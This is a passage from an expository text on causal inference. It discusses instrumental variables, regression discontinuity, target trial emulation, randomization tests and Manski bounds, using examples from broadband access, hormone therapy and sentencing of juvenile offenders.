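- The instrument is as good as random, so people with Z = 1 and people with Z = 0 are alike on average in everything else that matters.
- The instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- There are no defiers, whom the instrument pushes the opposite way.

Only the claim that the instrument shifts the treatment can be read straight from the data. Given all four, the calculation is the one used for the training course:

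complier effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, used the length of telephone wires in Germany as an instrument for broadband access. DSL, the country's early broadband, reached homes through the copper wires that ran to the local telephone exchange, and beyond about 4,200 metres the signal was too weak. West Germany had laid out the network in the 1960s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call, and planners in less built-up areas put exchanges wherever they could find a plot or a building. As a result, some municipalities had wires too long for DSL forty years later. Falck and colleagues studied 3,333 small municipalities without their own exchange, comparing those that shared the same one. They measured how turnout changed between the elections of 1995–1999, before broadband, and 2004–2008.

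The share of households with access to DSL was about 14 percentage points lower in municipalities beyond the threshold. From this difference, Falck and colleagues estimated that going from no DSL coverage to full coverage lowered turnout by 3.6 percentage points. They also found evidence that people were watching less television, which had been a main source of national political news, and spending more time on entertainment.

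An effect of 3.6 points and a 14-point difference in coverage imply that turnout differed by only about 0.14 × 3.6 = 0.5 points between lucky and unlucky municipalities. The formula divides this difference by 0.14, which also multiplies any error in it by about seven. Municipalities far from the exchange are often also further from shops and jobs. If that alone raised their turnout by a quarter of a point, it would account for half the estimated effect.

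Falck and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier study by Nina Czernich, which used distance to the exchange as the instrument and did not find that DSL lowered turnout. They prefer the threshold because a slightly longer wire can make DSL unavailable without making a place noticeably more remote. When they kept only municipalities within 2 kilometres of the threshold, the estimate grew to 4.8 points, which is some evidence that remoteness isn't producing the result.

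### Regression discontinuity

Some rules treat people differently depending on whether they are above or below a cutoff, such as an exam mark or an age limit. Regression discontinuity compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it. Imbens notes that psychologists developed the design in the early 1960s and that economists had hardly heard of it until the early 2000s.

The estimand is the average effect among people at the cutoff. If X is the score the rule uses and c is the cutoff, the identifying assumption is that E[Y(0) | X = x] and E[Y(1) | X = x] change smoothly as x passes c. This means that no factor affecting the outcome, other than the treatment, jumps at the cutoff.

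If everyone below the cutoff gets the treatment, the average outcome approaches E[Y(1) | X = c] from below and E[Y(0) | X = c] from above. The size of the jump is therefore E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c].

Suppose a government pays for fast internet in every town with fewer than 10,000 people. Without fast internet, a town's average distress would be 4 plus 0.1 for every thousand inhabitants, and the internet adds 1. Towns of 5,000 people then average 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, and towns of 15,000 also average 5.5, so comparing them would suggest that the internet had no effect. But the average is 6 just below 10,000 people and 5 just above, and this difference of 1 is the true effect.

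Studies of broadband in Britain have used the boundaries between telephone exchange areas, which households couldn't see. Sabatini (2023), in *The Behavioral, Economic, and Political Impact of the Internet and Social Media*, a review of 60 studies, explains that these areas were irregularly shaped, so neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary could have wires of very different lengths and therefore different speeds. Faber and colleagues used about 20,000 of these boundaries to study English pupils' test results from 2000 to 2008, and found that faster internet had no significant effect on how long pupils studied or how productively they learned. A follow-up restricted to 14-year-olds between 2005 and 2008 found that faster connections improved test scores.

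The assumption is that families on the two sides of the line were otherwise alike. This becomes harder to believe over time, because richer families may move to the faster side. Another study in the review found that fast broadband raised house prices, which suggests that buyers will pay for speed. If richer families do move, parents' income will change at the line along with connection speed, and a researcher would count any effect of that income on test scores as an effect of broadband.

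### What broadband studies have to assume

Economists call these studies natural experiments because circumstances outside the researcher's control determined who got the treatment, in a way that may resemble chance. They seldom have data on what people did online, so they usually count everyone with access as treated. They therefore estimate the effect of having the internet available, much like an intention-to-treat effect. The table lists more examples that Sabatini describes.

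| Place and period | Source of variation | Reported effect of access | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2000–2008 | Public money reached municipalities in different years | More reported sex crimes | Crime would have followed the same trend in municipalities funded early and late |
| Spain, 2007–2019 | Companies extended fibre cables to provinces at different speeds | More hospital diagnoses of mental and behavioural problems in adolescents, mostly girls | Nothing that set the pace of building also affected adolescents' mental health |
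| Italy, 2001–2013 | Some municipalities were nearer to a major exchange when broadband arrived | More diagnosed mental disorders among the young, but not among older people | Diagnoses would have followed the same trend in municipalities near and far |
| Africa, 1995–2010 | Lightning damages mobile phone antennas and slows the spread of coverage | More protest during economic downturns | Lightning was not linked to trends in protest in any other way |

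Lightning is easier to accept as random than a company's building plans because nobody chooses where it strikes. But it is less likely to satisfy the condition that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Storms also bring rain, which affects harvests, and a run of bad harvests may lead to protests. The study of Africa is credible only if it separates the effect of lightning on antennas from the effect of weather on farming.

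*Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) relies on a Norwegian public broadband programme that could not afford to build everywhere at once. Municipalities applied for money with a project plan, and an independent committee judged the plans, so the funding was not assigned at random. Well-run municipalities may have written better applications and also kept better police records. The study's estimates depend on the assumption that the timing of the money was unrelated to anything else that was changing the number of reported sex crimes.

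*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) used the wire-length threshold to study a similar question in Germany, and found no effect on rape and a reduction in child sex abuse. The internet may have had different effects in the two countries. The results may also differ because the compliers do, since in Norway they are places whose internet use depended on when public money arrived, and in Germany they are places whose access depended on a few hundred metres of copper wire. Or one of the instruments may not be valid. We can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

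Researchers have used the Norwegian programme to study many other outcomes, including stock market investment (Hvide, Meling and Mogstad), newspaper sales and unemployment. In a study of firms, economists compared businesses that adopted broadband because their municipality got the infrastructure early with businesses that had not because theirs got it late. The advisory body What Works Growth gives this method at most 4 out of 5 for research quality. But early infrastructure also put a firm's customers and competitors online, which could change its output even if it never subscribed. It is therefore doubtful that the instrument, early infrastructure, works only through the firm's own adoption, as the method requires, and the method's score doesn't show whether this condition holds here.

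### Target trial emulation

Medical researchers often have records of who took which drug but no natural experiment, so they adjust for measured confounders. Many of their worst mistakes come from careless comparisons rather than unmeasured confounders. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid those mistakes.

The researcher first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as the records allow. *Assumptions in Causal Inference* (D'Agostino McGowan) lists seven parts of the protocol: eligibility criteria, treatment, assignment, length of follow-up, outcome, the causal effect to be estimated and the analysis plan. In a trial, people become eligible, receive their assignment and enter follow-up at essentially the same moment, called time zero. An observational researcher has to choose that moment afterwards, and often chooses badly.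 *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational studies of drugs in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

One of their examples compares lung cancer patients who had surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who had none. Suppose surgery does nothing, that 100 patients plan to have it and 100 don't, and that 20 in each group die within six months. Ten of the patients who planned surgery die before their operation. If a researcher sorts patients by whether they actually had surgery, those ten count as patients without it. The surgery group then has 10 deaths among 90 patients (11%), and the other group has 30 deaths among 110 (27%). A useless operation appears to cut the death rate by more than half, because patients had to survive until the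 operation to be in the surgery group. Epidemiologists call the time between diagnosis and surgery immortal time.

The error can be as large in real data. In a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning treated patients died at roughly half the rate of the others. After the researchers aligned time zero as in a trial, the ratio was 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the result of an actual trial.

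Aligning time zero is harder when a patient's strategy isn't yet clear at diagnosis. Researchers can copy each patient into both groups and follow each copy until the patient does something that the copy's assigned strategy rules out. A copy in the "no surgery" group, for example, leaves the analysis on the day of the operation. The remaining copies are no longer typical, so researchers give extra weight to those that resemble the ones that left. This works only if the records contain the reasons patients did or didn't have surgery.

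Emulation therefore fixes eligibility, the starting time and the comparison, but it doesn't make the groups exchangeable. Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, say that it solves problems caused by incorrect design but not those caused by limited data. According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, the only unavoidable difference between the target trial and its emulation is how people come to be treated. The researcher therefore still needs detailed data on confounders.

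A study of social media could enrol only teenagers who have never had an account, begin follow-up when some of them open one, and track everyone for a year. If anxious teenagers are more likely to open accounts and the researcher has no record of anxiety, the estimate in the earlier example would still be 3 instead of 1.

*Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) argues that even the word "emulation" suggests more likeness to a randomised trial than observational data can achieve. Supporters of the method share some of this worry. The reporting checklist by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, tells researchers to avoid the phrase "emulated trial" because readers may think the patients were randomised.

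### The same data under two designs

The best-known case for emulation concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. In observational studies, women who took combined hormones had about two thirds the risk of coronary heart disease of women who didn't. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* compares this relative risk of 0.66 with the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of over 16,000 women, which in 2002 found a hazard ratio of 1.29, an increase in risk.

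Much of the conflict between the observational and trial results came from which women were compared, though confounding had seemed the obvious explanation. One observational study had compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't. Hansford and colleagues describe how other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who weren't, and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

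In an invented example, 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. In the first year, 40 of the women on hormones have heart attacks, compared with 20 of the others. In the second year the numbers are 15 and 20, because many of the most vulnerable women on hormones have already had a heart attack. Over the two years, hormones cause 15 extra heart attacks. But a study that begins in the second year, and enrols only women who haven't had a heart attack, would find 15 heart attacks among women on hormones and 20 among the others, so hormones would look protective.

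The analysis of starters estimates what happens to a woman after she begins treatment, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to start. The analysis of current users describes women who got through the risky early years. It doesn't give the effect of continuing either, because hormones had already removed vulnerable women from the users but not from the non-users. *Point*, an article defending the study of people already on a treatment, argues that such data can still be useful if researchers account for how long each person has been treated. When researchers did this in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, the heart disease results were consistent with the trial's.

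The German turnout data also produced two different estimates, and it is harder to say why they differ. Besides using the wire-length instrument, Falck and colleagues compared how turnout changed in municipalities with more and less DSL coverage, as in difference-in-differences. In the same 3,333 municipalities, this comparison gave a fall of 0.4 points (95% interval from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.2), while the instrument gave a fall of 3.6 points (1.6 to 5.5).

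Falck and colleagues attribute the gap to bias in the simple comparison, because companies installed DSL where people were richer and better educated, and such people vote more. But the two designs also estimate different effects. The simple comparison uses all the differences in coverage between municipalities, while the instrument uses only those due to the length of the wire and estimates the effect in places where that length affected coverage. Both estimates could be correct if DSL discouraged far more voters in those places than elsewhere.

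An effect nine times as large in one set of small municipalities as in the whole group seems unlikely, so bias probably accounts for most of the gap. A second instrument points the same way. Among 1,800 municipalities beyond the threshold, Falck and colleagues compared those with a nearer exchange available to those without one and estimated a fall of 3.4 points, though with a much wider margin of error.

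## The argument that no study design establishes causation by itself

The German turnout data gave two estimates, a fall of 0.4 points and a fall of 3.6. The data were the same, so choosing between the estimates meant deciding which assumptions were easier to believe. Some researchers and philosophers think that every causal study is like this, randomised trials included, and that no study design establishes causation by itself. Their argument has four steps:

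1. A causal effect compares two outcomes, and nobody ever observes both.
2. Data therefore cannot reveal the effect without assumptions.
3. A study design gives a reason to believe an assumption. It does not remove the need for one.
4. A causal conclusion is therefore no more credible than the least credible assumption it needs.

Nancy Cartwright's 1994 slogan "No causes in, no causes out" means that researchers cannot get a causal conclusion from correlations alone and have to start with some causal knowledge. In a randomised trial, that includes knowing that random assignment affected people's outcomes only by determining who got the treatment. Deaton and Cartwright use the slogan to argue that researchers can balance the arms of a trial on the causes that matter only if they already know what those causes are.

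### What data show without assumptions

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to starting from potential outcomes, arguing that their existence is a metaphysical assumption that no evidence could confirm or refute. This is a reasonable worry about the notation, but the argument doesn't depend on the notation. A doctor who refuses to discuss what would have happened to Zeus without a heart transplant still wants to predict how her next patient will do with and without one. To learn this from past patients, she has to assume that those who got transplants were comparable to those who didn't.

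Data alone rule out some answers. *A Fundamental Equivalence between Randomized Experiments and Observational Studies* (Cole, Hudgens and Edwards, 2016) gives an example in which people choose whether to take a treatment. Of 1,000 people, 500 take it and 50 of them fall ill, while 100 of the other 500 fall ill. The treatment appears to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Without assumptions about why people chose as they did, the data only limit the true effect to a range.

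| | Ill if everyone took it | Ill if nobody took it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable case | 50 (5%) | 600 (60%) | −55 points |
| Least favourable case | 550 (55%) | 100 (10%) | +45 points |

In the most favourable case, all 500 people who took the treatment would have fallen ill without it, and none of the others would have fallen ill with it. In the least favourable case, none of the 500 would have fallen ill without the treatment, and all of the others would have fallen ill with it.

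Before anyone collected data, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100 points, so the records halve the range. *Unifying Statistical and Mathematical Modeling Through a Causal Inference Lens* (2025) makes the same general point and adds that narrowing the range further requires extra assumptions. The range always includes zero, however many people the researcher studies, because each person might have had the same outcome with or without the treatment. Observational records alone therefore can't show that a treatment has any effect.

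Cole and colleagues then compare this study with a randomised trial that has lost half its outcomes. The trial assigns 500 people to each arm but learns the outcomes of only 250 in each. Of these, 25 are ill in the treated arm and 50 in the control arm. If all the missing controls are ill and none of the missing treated people are, the rates of illness are 5% in the treated arm and 60% in the control arm. If it is the other way round, they are 55% and 10%. The difference between the arms can again be anywhere from −55 to +45 percentage points.

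The two studies give the same range because each lacks half of the outcomes it needs. In the observational study, everyone is missing one of two potential outcomes, and the researcher doesn't know how people came to be in one group or the other. In the trial, random assignment allows the people in each arm to represent everyone, so the only gap comes from the half of the outcomes that are missing. The range narrows as fewer outcomes are missing and becomes a single number when none are. Cole and colleagues conclude that a feasible trial is preferable to an observational study as long as it loses fewer than half its outcomes.

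### Fisher's test of no effect on anyone

The best counterexample to the claim that data cannot establish causation without assumptions is a test devised by Ronald Fisher, who made the case for random assignment in the 1920s. Alwyn Young later used the test to recheck economics trials. Suppose eight teenagers join a trial, and the researcher draws four at random to give up social media for a month. At the end, those four have distress scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the others have 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average score is 3 points lower among those who gave it up.

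1. Suppose that giving up social media has no effect on anyone. Then each teenager would have had the same score in either group, and all eight scores were going to be 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 whatever the draw.
2. There are 70 ways to draw four people out of eight, and the researcher made them equally likely.
3. Under the supposition in step 1, the researcher can work out the result of every possible draw. Only one of the 70, the draw that actually happened, puts the four lowest scores together in the group that gave up social media.
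4. So either giving up social media affected somebody, or a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 70 (1.4%) occurred.

The 1 in 70 comes entirely from the random draw, so this reasoning needs no list of confounders and no statistical model of distress. It also doesn't need the assumption of no interference, because the hypothesis being tested is that the treatment affects nobody, which already rules out effects on friends. If the teenagers had chosen their own groups, the 70 groupings would not have been equally likely, and the same eight scores would have been very weak evidence of an effect.

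Some causal premises remain. The researcher must have made the draw honestly and collected every score, and being drawn must have changed the scores only by changing social media use. But these premises mostly concern the researcher's own conduct, and they are much easier to defend than a claim to have measured every reason why teenagers use social media.

The test indicates that the treatment affected at least one of these eight people, but not how many or by how much. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains that this reasoning, called design-based, concerns only the people in the study. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions.

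### An assumption that the researcher makes true

The biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to treating random assignment as just another reason to believe an assumption. In *Causal by Design*, Harrell (2026) argues that in the simplest kind of trial, only the treatment or chance can explain a difference between the arms. Statistical analysis measures how much chance could have contributed, so the researcher can reach a causal conclusion by elimination. On this view, formal tools for causal inference, such as causal diagrams, are optional.

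He is right that randomisation differs in kind from the other designs, a difference that the third step of the argument understates. A researcher who draws names at random makes the groups exchangeable on average by her own action, whereas one who uses the length of telephone wires as an instrument hopes that the planners of the 1960s happened to create comparable groups.

But Harrell's claim covers only trials in which the researcher measures every participant's outcome and asks no "what if" questions, such as what the drug would have done if everyone had taken it as instructed. He thinks that answering such questions takes formal causal inference. He also lists fourteen things that a method must address if it claims to do what trials do. Random allocation is one of them, but it does not settle others such as blinding, standardised measurement, equal follow-up in both arms and the reasons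 why patients enter and leave. A trial that is "causal by design" in his sense must therefore also be run well, and readers have to check whether it was.

Deaton and Cartwright go further and write that "any special status for RCTs [randomised controlled trials] is unwarranted". They don't rank other methods above trials either, because they think the best method depends on what researchers want to find out and what they already know. A researcher who knows the other causes of an outcome well enough to control them, as in a good laboratory experiment, will get a more precise answer by doing so than by randomising.

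One example is ECMO, a treatment for newborn babies with failing lungs that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Its inventors developed it in the 1970s from a good understanding of the disease, and in their early work deaths fell from 80% to 20%. They still felt compelled to run a randomised trial, in which each success with a treatment raised the chance that the next baby would receive it. One baby received the usual care and died, and eleven received ECMO and lived. That did not settle the matter, and in a further trial four of ten babies on the usual care died, compared with none of nine on ECMO.

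The case shows that researchers can have good grounds for a causal conclusion before they randomise anyone, and that insisting on a trial can lead to deaths. It also gives some support to randomisation, because 40% of the babies on usual care died in the later trial, compared with 80% in the earlier comparison. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the early work was right about the direction of the effect and may have exaggerated its size.

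Relying on prior knowledge also causes trouble when people disagree about what is known. Deaton and Cartwright discuss a school administrator who has long believed that parents' background matters and school quality doesn't. For this administrator, the most informative experiment would put deprived children in the supposedly good schools and privileged children in the supposedly bad ones. A colleague who believes that school quality matters would reject this design and could reasonably ask for random assignment. Deaton and Cartwright accept that trials are good at persuading a distrustful audience, but they worry that researchers who always discard prior knowledge will never build on it.

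Their rejection of any special status for randomised trials seems too strong. Where people know a lot and agree about it, a trial may add little. But they also say that when little prior knowledge is available, no method is likely to give well-supported conclusions, and Fisher's test is a counterexample. Researchers who knew nothing about the causes of distress could still learn from it that a treatment had some effect, which they couldn't learn from any observational design.

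### What a known propensity score adds

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has written that, once we understand why trials work, there is no need to "put them on a pedestal". Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, reply that a trial has an advantage even if an observational researcher has measured every confounder, because the trial's researchers know each person's propensity score. They build on a result that James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997.

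One of their simulations uses an extreme case for clarity. An app gives each of 1,000 people a score between 0 and 1, with many decimal places, and uses it to decide who sees a new feed. The range of scores is divided into 100,000 narrow bands, half of them "high" and half "low". The feed has no effect on anyone.

| | High bands | Low bands |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of seeing the new feed | 90% | 10% |
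| Chance of distress, with or without the feed | 90% | 10% |

1. The score is the only confounder, and the researcher has recorded it. The effect is therefore identified: with unlimited data, she could compare people with and without the feed in the same band and would find no difference.
2. She has only 1,000 people spread over 100,000 bands, so only about five pairs of people share a band. There is almost nobody to compare.
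3. If she ignores the score, the people who saw the feed look much worse off. Nine in ten of them come from high bands, so 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% are distressed. Among the others the figure is 18%. The gap is 64 points, and the true effect is zero.
4. Matching each person with somebody who has a nearly identical score doesn't help. The nearest match is typically dozens of bands away, and says nothing about whether the person's own band is high or low.
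5. If she doesn't know which bands are high, nothing in the records warns her. They look like the results of a coin-flip trial of a feed that really does raise distress by 64 points.

A sample of ten million people would fill these bands and solve the problem, but for any sample size there is a population with even narrower bands where the problem returns. So no sample is large enough to guarantee a good estimate in every population where the identifying assumptions hold, which statisticians describe as the lack of a uniformly consistent estimator. To get such a guarantee, the researcher has to add an assumption she can't verify from the data, usually that people with similar scores have similar outcomes or similar chances of treatment.

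Now suppose the app has logged each person's probability of seeing the feed. Of the 500 people in high bands, 450 see it and 405 of those are distressed. Of the 500 in low bands, 50 see it and 5 of those are distressed. The researcher divides each count of distressed viewers by the probability of seeing the feed, which gives 405/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 500 distressed people out of 1,000, or 50%. For people who didn't see the feed, she divides by the probability of not seeing it, which gives 45/0.1 + 45/0.9 = 500, also 50%. The estimated effect is zero, which is correct, and she didn't need any two people to share a band.

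She can also calculate a margin of error that is valid for every such population. If n is the number of people and every chance of treatment lies between δ and 1 − δ, then with at least 95% probability the estimated rate under treatment is within √(ln 40 / (2nδ²)) of the true one. With δ = 0.1, the margin is about 14 percentage points for 10,000 people and 1.4 points for a million. The usual formulas give narrower margins but rely on approximations.

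The result assumes that everybody in the trial complies and that no outcomes are missing. The population in the example is also contrived. If the confounder were age, nobody would expect the risk of illness to jump from 10% to 90% between people born a few minutes apart, so an observational researcher could reasonably assume that the risk changes smoothly. Aronow and colleagues think the danger is more realistic when algorithms assign treatments, because an algorithm may use hundreds of inputs and treat nearly identical people very differently. But the firm running the algorithm can record each person's probability of treatment, which gives researchers the same advantage as a conventional trial. That advantage comes from knowing the probability of treatment, and randomised trials are the most dependable way of knowing it.

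### Why needing assumptions does not make studies equal

Trials and observational studies both need assumptions, but that does not make them equally trustworthy. An observational study that adjusts for confounders needs almost everything a trial needs after randomisation, including accurate measurement, complete follow-up and a well-defined treatment. It also needs the researcher to have measured every confounder, and sometimes needs the outcome to change smoothly. If two studies are alike in every other way, the observational one depends on more assumptions, and the extra ones are the hardest to defend. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes identifying assumptions as untestable by nature and, without contradiction, calls randomisation the gold standard.

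Researchers can also see some failures more easily than others. In the Medly tutoring trial, they could count and report the students who missed the second test, but nobody can count unmeasured confounders. So many students missed that test that the trial's worst-case range was 21 marks wide. If students had chosen for themselves whether to use Medly, and all had taken the second test, the range would have been 35 marks wide.

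The ranking can change when the studies differ in other ways. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the usual preference for experiments to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that researchers should judge a study first by its internal validity (whether its findings are credible for the people in it) and only then by whether the findings apply to other people. Someone choosing a policy may care more about whether they apply to other people. In the earlier example, the trial full of anxious volunteers estimated an effect of 1.6 when the effect in the population was 1. An observational study of the whole population with a bias of 0.3 would have come closer.

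Miguel Hernán takes a position between these views, according to *The C-word, the P-word, and realism in epidemiology* (2019). He sees no difference in principle between the results of trials and those of observational studies, since both are associations that we can read as causal with more or less confidence. But he thinks the meaning of a trial's result is clearer, because a trial of "less social media" can't begin until somebody decides what participants will do, whereas an observational study can report an effect of "less social media" without anyone having defined the phrase. The paper argues that proposed restrictions on causal language don't solve this problem. Target trial emulation does avoid much of it.

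The claim that a conclusion is only as credible as its least credible assumption also needs qualifying. If a study needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The weakest assumption therefore sets only an upper limit on the conclusion's credibility. An assumption can also be certainly false and hardly matter. Almost every trial falls short of complete follow-up, but if it loses 1% of each arm, the worst-case range for a yes-or-no outcome is only 2 percentage points wide. We need to know how badly an assumption is likely to fail, as well as whether it is exactly true.

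### Causal language in medical journals

Medical journals have had to turn this argument into rules. For years, JAMA told authors to keep causal words, including "effect" and "efficacy", for randomised trials and to describe all other results as associations or correlations. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* also doesn't allow causal language in observational studies. A manuscript editor explained the reasoning in AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, writing that trials can assess whether a treatment works because they treat participants in controlled, standardised and closely monitored settings.

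In practice the rule has also affected trials. The Incidental Economist's *Causation is not correlation* criticises journals for requiring the same cautious wording in new analyses of old trials. Its example is the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Later papers used the same lottery to study other outcomes, such as emergency department visits and voting. The lottery was just as random for these outcomes, but there is good reason for caution about the results because researchers who go back to old data can pick the ones that look interesting.

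Readers seem to draw causal conclusions even when a paper avoids causal words. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022) found that "associate" was the most common word linking a treatment or exposure to an outcome, making up 45.7% of the linking words in abstracts, and that over half of the reviewers who rated it thought "association" implied at least some causation. In the experiment in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, people read research abstracts in either plainly causal or ambiguous statistical wording. They rated the study's design and analysis more highly when the wording was ambiguous, and thought its policy recommendations were at least as well supported. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* describes a related problem for guideline writers. Researchers who set out to study causes often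 avoid causal words in their conclusions, so guideline writers have to decide for themselves whether a causal statement is justified.

JAMA's editor-in-chief and one of its statistical editors proposed a different approach in 2024. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024), in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, argue that a rule based only on randomisation makes papers harder to criticise. If a paper claims to report only an association, a reviewer has little reason to ask about confounding, even though the authors and readers hope that the association is causal. The rule also suggests complacency about trials with high dropout or poor measurement. They want authors of observational studies to answer six questions instead:

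- What is the causal question?
- What quantity would answer it?
- What is the study design?
- What causal assumptions does the study make?
- How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
- Is a causal interpretation tenable?

Under Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo's proposal, authors could use causal language to describe their aims and methods, and discuss whether a causal interpretation of the results is justified, as long as they state that their conclusions depend on the assumptions holding. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo still prefer well-conducted trials and say that causal conclusions from observational studies are more speculative, all else being equal. They add that their proposal doesn't imply that most observational studies deserve a causal interpretation.

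Other JAMA editors published a companion note on what the proposal would mean for their journals. A follow-up, *Causal Language for Studies Using Difference-in-Differences Analyses*, covered one design. In September 2025, JAMA published Cashin and colleagues' checklist for studies that emulate a target trial. In the *BMJ* editorial *Guiding causal inference research in general medical journals* (2026), Feeney, Islam and Kurth report that only a few journals, including their own, decide on causal wording case by case. They endorse The BMJ's *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026), in which Labrecque and Kezios advise researchers with a causal question to report a causal estimate along with the assumptions it needs.

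This is better than a blanket ban, because readers learn what they would have to believe. But it could become a formality. Harrell complains that some researchers who emulate a target trial merely say they assume the data included all confounders. He sets a stricter standard for researchers who want to compare treatments using existing records. They should ask at least ten experts which factors influence doctors' decisions, without telling them which variables the records contain. They should also check that the records include every factor named, and audit the data's accuracy for at least 200 patients. Even then, he thinks such studies are usually hopeless, and that a study planned in advance can still fail if the experts forget an important confounder.

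## How identifying assumptions are judged credible

Harrell wants researchers to consult ten experts because a set of records can't show which important influences are missing from it. Most identifying assumptions have the same problem, since they are claims about outcomes that nobody observed. Parallel trends, for example, is a claim about how distress would have changed in the towns with fast internet if the internet had never come. If distress was already rising faster in those towns beforehand, the claim looks doubtful. But no data can confirm it, because both groups might have changed at the same rate for years and then diverged for a reason unrelated to the internet. Researchers therefore have to argue for their assumptions, and the quality of those arguments varies widely.

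### Grounds for believing an assumption

There are four common grounds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- **The researcher made it true.** Random assignment is the main example.
- **The researcher knows in detail how people came to be treated.** Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, and an app can log each person's probability of seeing a new feed. The researcher didn't control either process but can inspect it.
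- **The researcher tested its consequences.** If the assumption were true, certain patterns should appear in the data, and she looked for them.
- **The researcher only asserted it.** A paper may say that it assumes no unmeasured confounding and give no reason.

This ranking applies to assumptions, and a single study can rely on more than one kind. In the Medly tutoring trial, Harrison and colleagues used random assignment to make the two groups exchangeable, but applying the reported benefit to everyone who started requires an assumption about the missing students. Detailed knowledge can also make an assumption less credible. A committee judged the Norwegian municipalities' broadband applications on their merits, which is a reason to doubt that the early and late municipalities were alike.

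### Manski's law and his alternative

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2025) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. A strong assumption rules out more possibilities than a weak one. For example, the assumption that the two groups of towns would have changed by exactly the same amount can't be more likely to hold than the assumption that they would have changed by amounts within half a point of each other, because the second is true whenever the first is. But the first gives a single number for the effect, while the second gives only a range. A researcher with a fixed set of data therefore has to choose between a precise answer and a believable one. Manski adds that better data, or better knowledge of how people came to be treated,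 can ease the dilemma.

Manski's law of decreasing credibility gives no way to measure credibility. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible", and treats credibility as a subjective judgement. The law can be used to rank two assumptions when one implies the other, but not to decide whether the length of telephone wires is a more believable instrument than lightning.

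Manski instead starts with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reports the range of effects they allow, and then shows how far each extra assumption narrows that range. *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) applies this method to juvenile offenders in Utah. *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008) reports that judges sent 11% of 13,197 offenders to residential treatment, and that 77% of those reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. The simple difference suggests that residential treatment raised reoffending by 18 percentage points.

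In Cole and colleagues' example, without assumptions about the judges, the records give only a worst-case range for the effect of residential treatment. The reoffending rate would have been between 8.5% and 97.5% if judges had sent everyone to residential treatment, and between 52.5% and 63.5% if they had sent nobody. The effect is therefore between −55 and +45 percentage points.

To narrow this range, a researcher has to assume something about the judges.

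| Assumption | Effect on reoffending, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −55 to +45 |
| Judges chose whichever option made each offender less likely to reoffend | −3 to +36 |
| Judges sent the offenders who were most likely to reoffend anyway | −55 to +18 |
| Judges' choices were as good as random | +18 |

Manski and Nagin also assumed that offenders in different districts would respond alike to treatment, even though judges in those districts sentenced differently. Under this assumption, among offenders with one earlier referral to the juvenile courts, residential treatment raised reoffending by 7 to 19 points if judges chose the better option, and lowered it by 8 to 59 points if judges sent the worst offenders to residential treatment. The records are the same in both cases, and Tabarrok concludes that the answer depends much more on what we assume about the judges than on the data.

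The usual objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later came to agree. Manski replies that researchers who disagree about the stronger assumptions can at least agree on the wide range, and that a planner can act on it. If we knew only that the effect was between −55 and +45 points, sending every offender to residential treatment could turn out up to 45 points worse than the better choice, and sending nobody up to 55 points worse. Sending a random 55% would be at most 25 points worse.

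Few courts would sentence children that way. The bounds are more useful in practice for showing which disagreement matters. In Utah, the disagreement is about how judges decide, and a researcher could learn more about that by interviewing judges, but not by collecting another 13,000 records of the same kind.

### Balance checks

A balance check compares the recorded characteristics of the two groups before treatment. In a trial, a large difference in a large sample may mean that somebody interfered with the assignment. In an observational study, the check shows how much the groups differed initially and whether adjustment has made them more alike.

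The check covers only what the researcher recorded. In the earlier example of an imperfect anxiety questionnaire, users and non-users would match perfectly on its results after adjustment, even though many more users than non-users would actually be anxious.

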